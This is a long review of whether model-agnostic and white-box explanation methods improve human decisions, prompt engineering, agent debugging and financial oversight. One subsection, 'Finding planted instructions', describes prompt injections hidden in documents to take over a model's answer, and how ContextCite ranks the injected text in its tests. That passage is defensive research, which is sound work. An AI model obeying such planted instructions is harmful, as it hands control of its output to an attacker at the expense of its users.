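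A trial with doctors found a similar pattern, though it used white-box explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes how 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% accurate with a model's prediction, and 88.5% accurate with both the prediction and a heat map. Only the improvement from the prediction was statistically significant.

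Explanations should have a better chance of being useful when a model has a known fault, since they could alert the user to it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They randomly assigned clinicians at hospitals in 13 American states to see a model's predictions with or without explanations. The clinicians had to judge whether each patient's acute respiratory failure came from pneumonia, heart failure or COPD, a chronic lung disease.

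Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over their unaided level when they saw a sound model's predictions and explanations. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points when they saw the predictions of a deliberately biased model, and adding explanations did not prevent the drop. But the explanations had exposed the fault by highlighting irrelevant signs, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The explanations were image-based, a type that usually requires white-box access, and the model was not a large language model.

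### What the decision trials add up to

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, according to MIT Sloan, where Malone works. Pooling makes it possible to detect effects that are too small to show up in one trial. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two. It tended to do better when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI was more accurate. Whether people received explanations did not account for these differences.

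This comparison suits a lender that could let the model decide alone. A lender that must keep a loan officer in charge needs to know whether a chart explaining the model's estimate helps the officer more than the estimate alone. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies of classification tasks. A model with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations (the usual spread of scores between participants) compared with no help, but by only 0.09 compared with a model without explanations. The second figure is based on 7,706 participants.

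In the beer experiment, accuracy among people who saw only the model's answer and confidence had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. An improvement of 0.09 standard deviations would there amount to about one more correct answer in 200 reviews. The estimate also varies with the quality of the studies and, less clearly, with the kind of explanation:

| Studies included | Effect of adding explanations |
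|---|---|
| All | 0.09 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 |
| Some concerns about bias | 0.11 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 |
| Feature attributions | 0.11 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 |
| Counterfactual explanations and anchors | −0.02 |

The effect in the studies with a low risk of bias is not statistically significant, so the true benefit may be even smaller than 0.09. The differences between kinds of explanation could easily be due to chance, so the table gives no good reason to prefer SHAP to a counterfactual. Haag also found that a few unusual results caused most of the variation between studies. Explanations may therefore help considerably in some settings, but an average cannot show which settings those are.

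Neither meta-analysis is limited to model-agnostic methods or large language models. They are good evidence that explanations in general add little to a model's output in this kind of task, but weaker evidence about any particular method or current models.

### What ratings of quality measure

Many evaluations ask people what they think of an explanation, which is much easier than measuring their decisions. *MetaExplainer* (2025) presents a system that gives several kinds of explanation. Over 90% of its 20 test users responded positively on trust and curiosity, though the figures appear to count neutral answers as positive. Some still hesitated to use the system for decisions.

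Larger trials show that people's approval of explanations can differ widely from the effect on their performance. In the beer experiment, 70% of participants found the model's help useful when it came with hand-picked phrases, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. The figures for book reviews were 65% and 49%. The explanations did not make people significantly more accurate in either experiment. In a trial of 118 non-experts described in the medical imaging review, counterfactual explanations scored higher than LIME on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but Haag estimates that the effect of counterfactuals on decisions is close to zero.

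In *XAI-Arena*, Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) replaced most of the human raters with GPT-5.4, a leading language model in April 2026. It rated explanations of much simpler models, such as decision trees and small neural networks. The explanations came from SHAP, LIME, DiCE (which searches for counterfactuals) and two methods that summarise a model's overall behaviour. GPT-5.4 rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, while playing a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an ordinary user.

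Average ratings ranged from 5.70 for clarity to 2.89 for actionability, with faithfulness at 4.23 and transparency at 3.03. DiCE scored best for actionability and SHAP for faithfulness. These results fit the complaint that the explanations are easy to read but hard to act on. However, the ratings only record participants' impressions. For actionability, participants were asked "how much would the explanation help you take the right next step?" They did not take that step, so the experiment could not show whether it would have been right.

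A more serious weakness of the faithfulness ratings is that GPT-5.4 could not query the model to check whether the explanation was true. It was given the explanation, the name of the method and the type of model. The choice of method accounted for about 87% of the variation in the ratings, so GPT-5.4 may have drawn on what it had learned about SHAP's reputation, as a human expert might. Fleischhauer and colleagues compared the ratings with a deletion test and found a correlation of −0.13, where agreement would have produced a positive one. The ratings correlated much better with measures of stability (0.66 to 0.75), partly because SHAP scored higher than LIME on both, but a stable explanation can still be consistently wrong about the model.

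To compare GPT-5.4's ratings with people's, the researchers asked 48 participants to rate six explanations of two models' predictions about whether one customer would cancel a service. For the four explanations without charts, the average ratings from people and GPT-5.4 had a correlation of 0.69 across all eight qualities. Some of that agreement may be because both gave higher ratings for clarity than for actionability. For actionability alone, the correlation was −0.89, so GPT-5.4 ranked the explanations in nearly the opposite order from people. Four explanations are too few to establish a pattern, but the result does not support using GPT-5.4's ratings to choose the most actionable method.

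### Why explanations add so little

One cause is over-reliance, which means accepting a model's answer when it is wrong. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, explanations of the model's chosen answer made people more accurate when the model was right. For beer reviews and LSAT questions, they also made people less accurate when the model was wrong. The model misjudged 8 of the 50 beer reviews. If highlights lead someone to accept one more of the 42 correct answers and one more of the 8 wrong ones, their score stays the same.

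Trials that test only correct advice can miss this problem. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but all the advice in the study was correct. In such a trial, anything that makes people agree more with the model will improve their accuracy, even if it would make them accept its mistakes in practice.

More faithful explanations would not generally stop people from relying too much on a model. The LSAT explanations gave reasons for whichever answer the model had chosen, and people could find those reasons convincing whether or not the model had used them. A faithful explanation helps only if it reveals a fault and the user recognises it. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, the explanations revealed a fault, but the clinicians' accuracy did not recover.

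Bansal and colleagues tried to reduce over-reliance by having the explanation also highlight evidence for the other answer when the model was unsure. People then agreed with the model less often on those reviews. Agreeing less helps only when people can find the right answer without the model, and their overall accuracy did not rise significantly.

A related cause is that many explanations do not help people check the answer. A chart that gives income a large negative score may describe the model perfectly, but a loan officer cannot use it to check whether the income on the form is correct or whether this borrower will repay. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) estimates how much useful information explanations add to what people already know. They added very little in an experiment on judging sentiment, presumably because participants could read the text themselves. In an experiment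 on detecting deceptive texts, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. The paper recommends testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply the information they lack. Making explanations more faithful would not supply it, because faithfulness is about how well an explanation describes the model.

People might learn when to trust a model if they found out after each decision whether it had been right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues collected. Only 10 of the 74 studies had conditions with such feedback. When people saw explanations without feedback, the combination of person and AI did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback,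 the combination did 0.30 better, but the uncertainty range (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero.

This does not show that explanations work once people get feedback. None of the studies varied the feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the result, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge. Their measure also compares a person using the model with the better of the person or the model alone, not with a group that saw no explanations. In the beer experiment, for example, participants learned after every review whether they had been right, and those who saw LIME's highlights beat both unaided people and the model, but the group without highlights did just as well. Feedback can also be slow in practice, since it can take years for a loan officer to learn whether a borrower repays.

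Explanations can also be too coarse to help with a decision. In the trial with fraud analysts, LIME was the least popular method, probably because its explanations varied little from one transaction to the next. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) examines the same three methods with simulated users and finds that LIME named the same feature more often than the others did. An explanation that always puts the same feature first does little to help an analyst tell fraud from a legitimate purchase. It could still be faithful if the model relies most on that feature every time.

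For legitimate transactions, fraud analysts said they could consider all the features about equally important. A short list of top features suits that judgment badly, even if its scores are accurate. *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* (2026) points out that an explanation may compare a transaction with a similar one that received a different score, but analysts still have to work out how the difference fits with the model's behaviour on other transactions. In medicine, Orgad and colleagues note that a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, not which pixels affected it. In each case the user needs different units or a wider range of inputs. Explanation cards aim to provide some of this for tables, but they have not yet been tested with users.

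More faithful explanations would help when people make mistakes because an explanation misdescribes the model. That can happen more often for some groups than for others. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured the fidelity of model-agnostic surrogates on data about income, law students, intensive care and reoffending. Fidelity differed by up to 7% between groups, and for disadvantaged groups it was sometimes as much as 21% below the overall average. A lender that checks only average fidelity could therefore trust explanations that are much less accurate for some of its applicants. In a simulation, larger fidelity gaps led to less equal accuracy in decisions, but the researchers did not test this with real decision makers. Training the surrogates to give more weight to groups with low fidelity reduced some of the gaps but did not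 eliminate them.

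## Attempts to improve a system with the explanations

If an explanation gives a worked example in a prompt a score near zero, for instance, an engineer can delete the example and check whether accuracy falls. Orgad and colleagues complain that researchers mostly compare interpretability methods with one another, a practice they call "grading on a curve". They want to know whether a method beats ordinary alternatives such as rewriting the prompt or fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on examples of the desired behaviour. Only some of the experiments with model-agnostic explanations include this comparison.

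### A cheap model in place of an expensive one

An explanation can cost more than the resulting improvement is worth. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical engineer who wants to save money by removing unhelpful examples from a GPT-4o prompt. At 1,000 queries per LIME explanation, explaining the answers to 50 test questions takes 50,000 queries and costs more than $100.

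They propose explaining a cheaper model, such as a small Qwen 2.5, and using the result for GPT-4o. Because the two models may behave differently, they first check how well the explanations transfer:

1. They take inputs on which both models give the same answer and compute an explanation from each model.
2. They measure how well each explanation predicts GPT-4o's outputs on changed copies of the input. For each input they calculate d = (fidelity of the cheap explanation) − 0.9 × (fidelity of GPT-4o's own).
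3. They add inputs until the 95% confidence interval for the average of d lies entirely above or below zero, or until they reach 50 inputs. The cheap model passes if the interval is above zero.
4. After that, both models answer each new input once. If the answers match, the engineer uses the cheap explanation. If they differ, the engineer pays for GPT-4o's own.

Liu and colleagues report that this gives over 90% fidelity at 9.5% of the cost. They treat the cheap model as free, assuming it runs on the engineer's own computer. At commercial prices, the cost would be about 13% on average and about 21% for exam questions, based on their results for the best cheap models.

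The fidelity figure is relative to GPT-4o's own explanations. The next table shows how often the LIME surrogates correctly predicted GPT-4o's output on changed copies.

| Task | Surrogate fitted to GPT-4o | Surrogate fitted to Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 91.7% | 89.6% |
| Exam questions | 88.0% | 80.8% |
| Fake news | 84.0% | 78.3% |
| Long film reviews | 78.4% | 70.9% |

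In each row the second figure is more than 90% of the first, but for exam questions the share of wrong predictions rises from 12% to 19%. The figures for long reviews are also hard to interpret without a baseline. If 70% of the changed copies keep the original answer, a surrogate that always predicts that answer will be right 70% of the time.

### What the cheap model's explanation says about the original

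An explanation borrowed from another model can be faithful to GPT-4o's behaviour, because Liu and colleagues test it against GPT-4o's outputs. But it isn't evidence about GPT-4o's internal process, since the scores come from querying the other model.

Even the behavioural evidence is an average over a task. For any one input, the procedure checks only that both models give the same answer, and they may do so for different reasons. For example, both models might refuse a loan, Qwen because the applicant's income is falling and GPT-4o because of a branch code. Because the answers match, the lender would receive Qwen's explanation, which cites income, and an auditor looking for a fault specific to GPT-4o could miss it. Querying GPT-4o once with the income sentence deleted would expose the mistake if it still refused.

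The check works well for its stated purpose. When it passed a cheap model, the model's average fidelity met the 90% standard in 98.9% of cases. Liu and colleagues expect small and large models to diverge more on tasks that demand very strong reasoning. The engineer would then have to pay for GPT-4o's own explanations more often and would save less.

### Shorter prompts and cleaner examples

Liu and colleagues then used the explanations to shorten prompts. They ranked the worked examples in a prompt by Kernel SHAP score and removed the lowest-ranked ones as long as GPT-4o kept at least 90% of its original performance. They repeated this 15 times for each of eight tasks and compared the results with random deletion and two existing prompt-shortening tools, AttnComp and LLMLingua. AttnComp needs access to a model's internals, so they ran it on the cheap model.

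| How they chose what to remove | Average removed, eight tasks | Chemistry questions | Mathematics word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 45.9% | 29.0% | 25.3% |
| LLMLingua | 50.3% | 38.7% | 28.9% |
| AttnComp | 50.6% | 34.5% | 30.2% |
| SHAP on the cheap model | 55.4% | 41.0% | 35.5% |
| SHAP on GPT-4o | 60.5% | 49.2% | 37.2% |

The measured gain over simpler methods is modest, but the order of the last two rows suggests that explanations closer to the model's behaviour are more useful. Liu and colleagues say that the cheap explanations achieve 91.3% of the performance of GPT-4o's own, but random deletion achieves 76% by the averages in the table. The cheap explanations therefore deliver about two-thirds of the improvement over random deletion that GPT-4o's own explanations do. The paper also says that the compression loses no performance, although the rule allows a loss of up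 to 10%.

The engineer could also drop each example in turn and measure GPT-4o's accuracy on the test questions. They have to measure accuracy after each removal anyway to know when to stop. The comparison does not include this method, so we don't know how much SHAP adds to it.

To test data cleaning, Liu and colleagues added misleading examples to prompts until GPT-4o's accuracy fell below 80%, then removed every example with a negative explanation score. On questions about everyday physics, accuracy rose to 90.7% with the cheap model's scores and 91.5% with GPT-4o's own, compared with 79.6% after random deletion. On the other two tasks, accuracy with the cheap model's scores was 5 and 7 percentage points higher than after random deletion.

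Random deletion is a weak baseline because it removes good examples along with bad ones. An engineer who suspected bad examples would more likely use a language model to check each one for a wrong answer, or try the prompt without examples. GPT-4o is also several generations old, and a few bad examples may affect a newer model less.

### Tracing an answer to its sources

The reference material is often the part of the prompt worth changing. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for finding which sources in a prompt, usually single sentences, led to a particular statement. The method deletes random sets of sources, with each source equally likely to stay or go, and records the probability p that the model would still write the statement. It then fits a linear surrogate, as LIME does, but to log(p / (1 − p)) instead of p, because a linear formula can produce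 values below 0 or above 1, which are not valid probabilities. Each source's weight in the surrogate is its score.

In one example, the method scores 98 sentences about Antarctica using only 32 changed copies. It needs so few because it uses Lasso, which sets most weights to zero, on the assumption that only a few sources matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this assumption on news summaries and questions about Wikipedia articles, and found that few sentences changed a statement's probability by a factor of two or more. With 32 copies, the method matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients, similarity of meaning and leave-one-out. If a statement depended a little on every sentence, 32 copies would probably be too few.

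ContextCite is meant to find the sources that caused a model to make a statement, whether or not they support it. If a model misreads "income rose after 2022" and writes that income fell, that sentence should get a high score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used this to check answers from Llama-3-8B. They gave the model only the highest-scoring sources and asked it whether the statement followed from them. On 1,000 questions from each of two collections, this separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better than giving the model the whole text again.

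They also had the model answer the questions again using only the highest-scoring sources, and its answers improved on both collections. They computed the scores for both uses from 256 model calls per answer.

These gains are real, but both comparisons were only against using the whole text. Llama-3-8B is a small model from 2024, and language models often struggle to find relevant details in long texts, so any sensible way of shortening the text might have helped. A keyword search needs no extra model calls, and asking the model to quote the relevant sentences before answering needs one. Without a comparison with these methods, we cannot tell how much of the benefit required an explanation.

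### Finding planted instructions

The third use of ContextCite was to find prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document to take over the model's answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that the injected text got the highest score more than 95% of the time. That figure mostly reflects one attack on Llama-3-8B, where the method ranked the injection first in 90 of 91 cases. For Phi-3-mini, another small model, it ranked the injection first in 90% of 20 handwritten attacks and 85% of about 20 attacks that a program had optimised.

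All these cases involved attacks that had changed the model's output. Some sentence always ranks first, even in a harmless document, so the ranking alone cannot be used to detect an attack. A person can use it to decide where to look once an answer seems wrong.

One of the method's apparent failures shows how useful this can be. Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a town in New York State, and ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire, rather than to the planted text. The researchers found that the model refused even without the planted text, so ContextCite had identified a cause that they had not put there.

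### Faster successors

Later methods mostly try to reduce the computation required. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates leave-one-out scores with a smaller model, which is faster but loses some faithfulness. AT2, the method in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), gives up model-agnostic access instead. It uses the model's attention weights, which show how strongly each attention head draws on each earlier token. Some heads predict influence much better than others, so AT2 learns how much to rely on each one. Its training data come from deleting random parts of 2,000 prompts, 32 times each.

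Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs of the model. Scoring the sources of a new answer then takes less than half the time of one run, while ContextCite needs at least 32 runs. AT2's scores were about as accurate as those of surrogates fitted to many changed copies. Using AT2's scores to cut irrelevant passages from 4,000 questions improved the answers more than using scores from a surrogate fitted to 32 copies.

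White-box access reduced the compute needed for this explanation but did not make it more detailed. AT2 still gives one score to each sentence or token, and the engineer still uses the scores to delete text.

In *Shapley Context Pruning*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) train a small network to rank sentences by Shapley values, using sentences that people marked as relevant to each question. This moves further from explanation, because the ranking predicts which sentences should be useful rather than which ones a particular language model used. Their tests also include an ordinary keyword search (BM25), a simple rival that the ContextCite experiments lacked. Keyword search did best at finding one planted fact in a long text, because the planted sentence usually shared words with the question.

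### Failures spread over many steps

Language models increasingly work as agents, which take a series of actions such as searching a database or changing a booking. Suppose a lender's agent reads a loan application, looks up the applicant's bank records, calculates a debt ratio and writes a decision. After the lookup, it records the applicant's monthly income as annual income in its notes, and it later refuses the loan.

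Scoring each sentence of the application would not reveal this mistake. The income sentence may correctly get a high score, because the refusal depends on it, but the score doesn't show that the agent misread the figure, or at which step. Deleting a sentence could also make the agent look up different records, so the sentence's score would combine the effects of everything that happened afterwards.

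In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared feature attribution with execution traces, which are logs of an agent's actions and their results. They collected 50 runs of an airline customer-service agent based on o4-mini and 33 runs of a web assistant based on GPT-4.1. GPT-5 then checked each trace for violations of six requirements, such as choosing the right tool or keeping track of the task's state.

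In the airline runs, GPT-5 found state-tracking errors in 53% of failures and 19% of successes. The success rate was 38% in runs with such an error and 74% in runs without one. These percentages fit 19 failures and 31 successes, but the paper reports 22 and 28. Chance may account for part of the difference, because only 16 runs had the error and this difference was the largest of the six. The web assistant succeeded only twice, too few times to show what distinguishes success from failure.

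Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that attribution methods cannot reliably diagnose an agent's failures. Their experiment does not test that claim directly, because they ran SHAP on a simple model fitted to predict success from GPT-5's six labels, not on the agent itself. The labels don't record when an error occurred, so no method could have recovered that from them. SHAP also gave tool errors nearly as much weight as errors in tracking the state, even though runs with tool errors succeeded more often (70%) than runs without them (57%). An engineer who chose what to repair by the size of the scores could easily start with the wrong problem.

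Running SHAP on the agent itself would cost roughly $430 to explain one failure. Scoring 20 sentences by adding them in 100 random orders takes about 1,900 runs, and each airline run costs about 23 cents.

It may be more practical to explain one step at a time. An engineer could treat the agent's notes and the results of its lookups as sources, and apply ContextCite to the refusal. If the note with the wrong income scored high, the engineer could find the step that produced it and explain that step. Cohen-Wang and colleagues already use AT2 similarly to trace a model's final answer to parts of its written reasoning. Chaduvula and colleagues accept that scores for single steps can help if the engineer also knows what the agent could have done instead and what information it had.

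*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) notes that traces are often too long and complex to inspect directly, and proposes generating shorter explanations from them. Chaduvula and colleagues say that their labels are coarse, depend on GPT-5's judgment and show correlations rather than causes. They also did not use either kind of explanation to repair an agent, so their experiment shows that traces can locate an error more precisely, but not that this leads to a better agent.

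### Whether white-box findings are easier to act on

If model-agnostic explanations are too coarse, as critics complain, then white-box methods should be easier to act on because they can point to a single component. Researchers have tested this most directly through steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it runs to alter its behavior. One approach uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. If a feature seems to stand for formal language, an engineer can strengthen it to make the output more formal. The obvious alternative is to ask for formal language in the prompt.

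*AxBench* (2025) compares these options and finds that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. Orgad and colleagues summarise its result as showing that prompting and fine-tuning often beat interpretability methods at steering. This is strong evidence that a finer explanation does not necessarily give better control.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the benchmark underestimated sparse autoencoders. When they selected and labelled the features with a supervised procedure, steering came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning. The features can therefore work for steering, but choosing the right ones takes extra supervision, and the method they nearly match requires no explanation of the model.

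Prompting is still the baseline that steering methods have to beat. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) presents a steering method designed to imitate the effect of a prompt. *RealControlBench* (October 2026) compares six steering methods with ordinary prompting on tasks that include an agent's choice of tools.

Steering is only one use of white-box findings, and Orgad and colleagues list others that have worked better. One is influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. In one robotics project, researchers used them to remove harmful demonstrations and matched or beat the best earlier results with 33% of the original training data. A whole training example is a coarse unit, but it is easy to delete. By contrast, Orgad and colleagues give "layers 7 and 9 interact together" as an example of a finding too obscure for a developer trying to fix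 a failure. In these cases, whether an engineer can change the thing an explanation identifies matters more than how small that thing is.

Orgad and colleagues also describe barriers largely unrelated to granularity. Journals and conferences accept papers on new methods without requiring a demonstrated use, and reviewers may dismiss practical demonstrations as "merely engineering". Experiments often use small models and simplified tasks, and the methods require expertise that is rare outside the field. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers drew criticism from at least one reviewer for not being actionable enough.

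Model-agnostic methods don't need a model's weights, but they have to meet the same standard of evidence as white-box methods. Orgad and colleagues ask for a comparison with prompting and fine-tuning, and for a check that the change leaves the model's other abilities intact. The prompt-shortening experiment measured performance only on the task whose prompt it shortened. A lender that removed half the examples from its prompt would also need to test the unusual loan applications that those examples may have been included to cover.

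## How firms, researchers and regulators use the explanations

People use feature attribution widely, even though trials have found little improvement in decisions. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed researchers and practitioners about a recent project. They analysed answers from 34 people who had explained a model after training it, and excluded nine others who had used only models simple enough to read directly. Of the 34, 24 (71%) had used feature attribution, but they used 16 different techniques.

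Fifteen people (44%) said that the explanations had helped significantly, and 11 said moderately. Yet 15 did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 13 (38%) had trouble fitting explanations into their work. Respondents could give several answers when asked how they had checked that the explanations were correct:

| Check | People (of 34) |
|---|---|
| Compared the explanation with expert knowledge | 15 |
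| Ran sanity checks suited to the subject | 13 |
| Used a quantitative measure | 12 |
| Ran a user study | 4 |
| None, but the explanation matched their expectations | 5 |
| None, and they were unsure whether it was correct | 3 |

The most common check measures plausibility, so an explanation that correctly exposes a credit model's reliance on the branch code could fail it.

The survey had only 34 respondents, of whom 24 worked in academia and six in industry. Even if the sample had been random, a result of 44% would be compatible with a true share from about 29% to 61%. It was not random, and Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. Only three respondents gave compliance with regulations as a goal, so the survey is also weak evidence about banks that explain models because a supervisor expects it.

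Moshkovitz and colleagues also had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences claimed. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included a user study. Only 18% were mainly about feature attribution, the kind of explanation that most of the survey's respondents used.

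The researchers checked 25 of Gemini's answers by hand and agreed with 22. An error rate of 12% would not change the conclusion that most papers propose new methods. But it is about as large as the reported share of user studies, so that share could be quite wrong. Gemini also classified 76% of the papers as claiming to demonstrate a practical benefit, such as debugging a model, but it did not assess whether the experiments supported the claim.

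### Charts that people take at face value

A faithful chart can still mislead someone who doesn't read it critically. Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed this in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). They gave 11 data scientists at a technology company a table of census records, a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000, and a tool for explaining the model. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature that users can see directly.

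The researchers had planted problems in the data. For example, they changed the recorded age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the model's predictions jump at that age. Four of the 11 participants noticed that something was wrong. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

The charts correctly showed the jump, because the model had learned it. A more faithful method would not have helped two of the participants. One, who used the additive model, said that age 38 had the most positive influence on income, couldn't explain why, and concluded that it "makes sense". The other trusted SHAP because it was publicly available and "must be doing something right".

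Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Some saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. They had less confidence in the model than the other participants but considered it just as ready to deploy, and few voiced suspicion. People who used SHAP also made more mistakes than users of the additive model on simple questions about the charts.

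Participants in the 2020 experiment were explaining small models of tabular data, and people who work with explanations now may know more about their limits. But a chart explaining a large language model looks much the same, and it is harder to check against the data because each prompt can have different features.

### Scores mistaken for effects

Business researchers often treat SHAP and LIME scores as facts about the world, such as what makes customers leave, when the scores describe only a model. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, examined 150 business papers that used either method. They found that 42% clearly made this mistake and another 15% used wording that readers could take that way. Leading journals had published 76% of the papers with the clear mistake and 73% of the whole sample, so they seem to have been no better than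 other journals at catching it.

The inference can be wrong because the model hasn't learned how the world works, or because the score doesn't show what happens in the model when a feature changes. The second problem arises even if the model is perfect, because the sign of a SHAP score depends partly on whether the person's value for that feature is above or below average, as the example of the applicant with a below-average income showed.

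Ragodos and colleagues demonstrated this with invented loan applicants and an approval rule they wrote themselves. They trained a neural network on the applicants and used SHAP to explain its output for one of them, John. The rule counts late payments against an applicant. John had none in the past two years, while the average applicant had about 12. SHAP gave this feature John's largest positive score, which is reasonable because his clean record helps him. But many of the business papers treat a positive score as a positive effect. A researcher who did so here would conclude that paying late helps people get loans.

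Across 100 applicants, the signs of the SHAP scores matched the signs of the true effects no better than random signs did. But even a perfect explanation of a perfect linear model would have the "wrong" sign for every applicant who is below average on a feature, usually about half of them, so this result is less bad for SHAP than it sounds.

LIME's errors need a different explanation, because Ragodos and colleagues used a version that estimates slopes. In 100 further simulations with simple linear rules, the signs of its slopes were right only about half the time when there were more than 20 features. Ragodos and colleagues trace such errors partly to LIME's settings, such as too few changed copies or too narrow a neighbourhood. The neural networks may also have predicted accurately without learning the true rule, in which case a faithful explanation of the network would not match that rule.

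Dividing each SHAP score by the person's difference from the average for that feature corrects the sign if the model is linear. In the loan simulation, this raised the correlation between SHAP's ranking of the features and the true ranking from about 0 to about 0.6. Some errors remained even when the network had a nearly perfect ROC-AUC of 0.99. Part of the mismatch comes from how the researchers defined the right answer. Married applicants were more likely to have a cosigner, and the researchers counted that advantage as an effect of marriage. The network received marriage and cosigner as separate features, so a faithful explanation could credit the advantage to the cosigner.

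Ragodos and colleagues recommend using the scores to suggest hypotheses and other methods to test them. A SHAP chart may show that a lender's model favours applicants with long credit histories, but the lender would likewise need separate evidence that such applicants are more likely to repay.

### What financial firms use

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports on a larger survey of 118 firms, conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority, another British regulator. Among firms already using AI, 81% used some explanation method. The most popular were feature importance (72%), which gives a general ranking of the features, and Shapley values (64%). More than half of the firms used at least three methods.

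Most of this activity probably involved models other than large language models. Gradient boosting models, which combine many decision trees, made up 32% of reported AI uses. Foundation models, which include large language models, made up 17%. Firms can also calculate Shapley values for decision trees quickly with a white-box program, so the 64% includes an unknown share of explanations that are not model-agnostic.

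Firms increasingly buy models that they cannot inspect. In a 2024 survey, 46% of the firms that used AI or planned to said that they only partly understood the technology, largely because other companies had supplied it. The share of firms using AI had risen from 75% to 86% by the survey's next edition, in October 2026, according to Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026). A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), adds that outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said that they understood those systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances.

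About 100 firms completed the 2026 survey, and their answers were self-reported. Even so, the figures describe the situation best suited to model-agnostic methods, where a bank rents a model that it can only query.

### What financial supervisors recommend

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) discusses what supervisors should ask of such a bank. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, published the paper, but the views are the researchers' own. The paper recommends explanation techniques for complex models and lists five limitations of those techniques. The last column of the table suggests how a lender could check for each one.

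| Limitation | What can go wrong | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | The explanation does not match the model's actual decision | Use it to predict the output for a changed application, then query the model |
| Instability | A small change in the input produces a very different explanation | Explain several nearly identical applications |
| Inability to generalise | The explanation does not hold for a wider population | Test it on other applicants |
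| No ground truth | Nobody agrees on how to measure whether an explanation is correct or complete | Train a similar model with a planted cue |
| Misleading interpretations | A misleading explanation looks plausible | Ask users to predict the model's outputs from it |

People easily misunderstand these methods, and the paper itself misdescribes LIME in a footnote. LIME gives more influence to changed copies of the input that are close to the original, and scores each feature by how the output varies with it. The footnote instead describes LIME as giving higher weights to risk factors that leave the output similar to the original. By that description, a factor that the model ignored would get the highest weight.

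Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that supervisors could allow a model that falls somewhat short of their standards for explanation if it performs clearly and significantly better than simpler models. In return, the bank would have to test whether the model gives stable outputs, monitor it, keep people in charge and be ready to switch it off. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, they suggest that supervisors could permit complex models only for certain kinds of risk, or set a minimum for the capital requirement that the model produces.

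This would let banks use better models, but it is hard to apply. A supervisor would need to measure how far a model falls short, and there is no agreed way to do that (the fourth limitation in the table). Human oversight may also be a weak safeguard. In the hospital trial, clinicians who saw a biased model's predictions along with its explanations still made more mistakes than they did unaided.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that under existing guidelines, a model that is hard to explain gets a higher risk rating, which then requires the bank to explain it more thoroughly. The guidelines differ on models from outside suppliers. In the United Arab Emirates, a model that the bank does not fully understand is unfit for use, which would seem to exclude every commercial language model. The American guidance that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed lets banks rely more on sensitivity analysis,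 which means changing the inputs and observing the outputs. Under that approach, model-agnostic methods could become a bank's main evidence.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise guidance that the International Association of Insurance Supervisors issued in July 2025. Under the guidance, insurers could be allowed to deploy complex AI systems if they also use tools such as Shapley values or LIME, with recognition of the tools' limitations. If the risks are high or the tools are inadequate, insurers could consider simpler models instead. The guidance also recommends more technical detail for auditors and supervisors than for customers.

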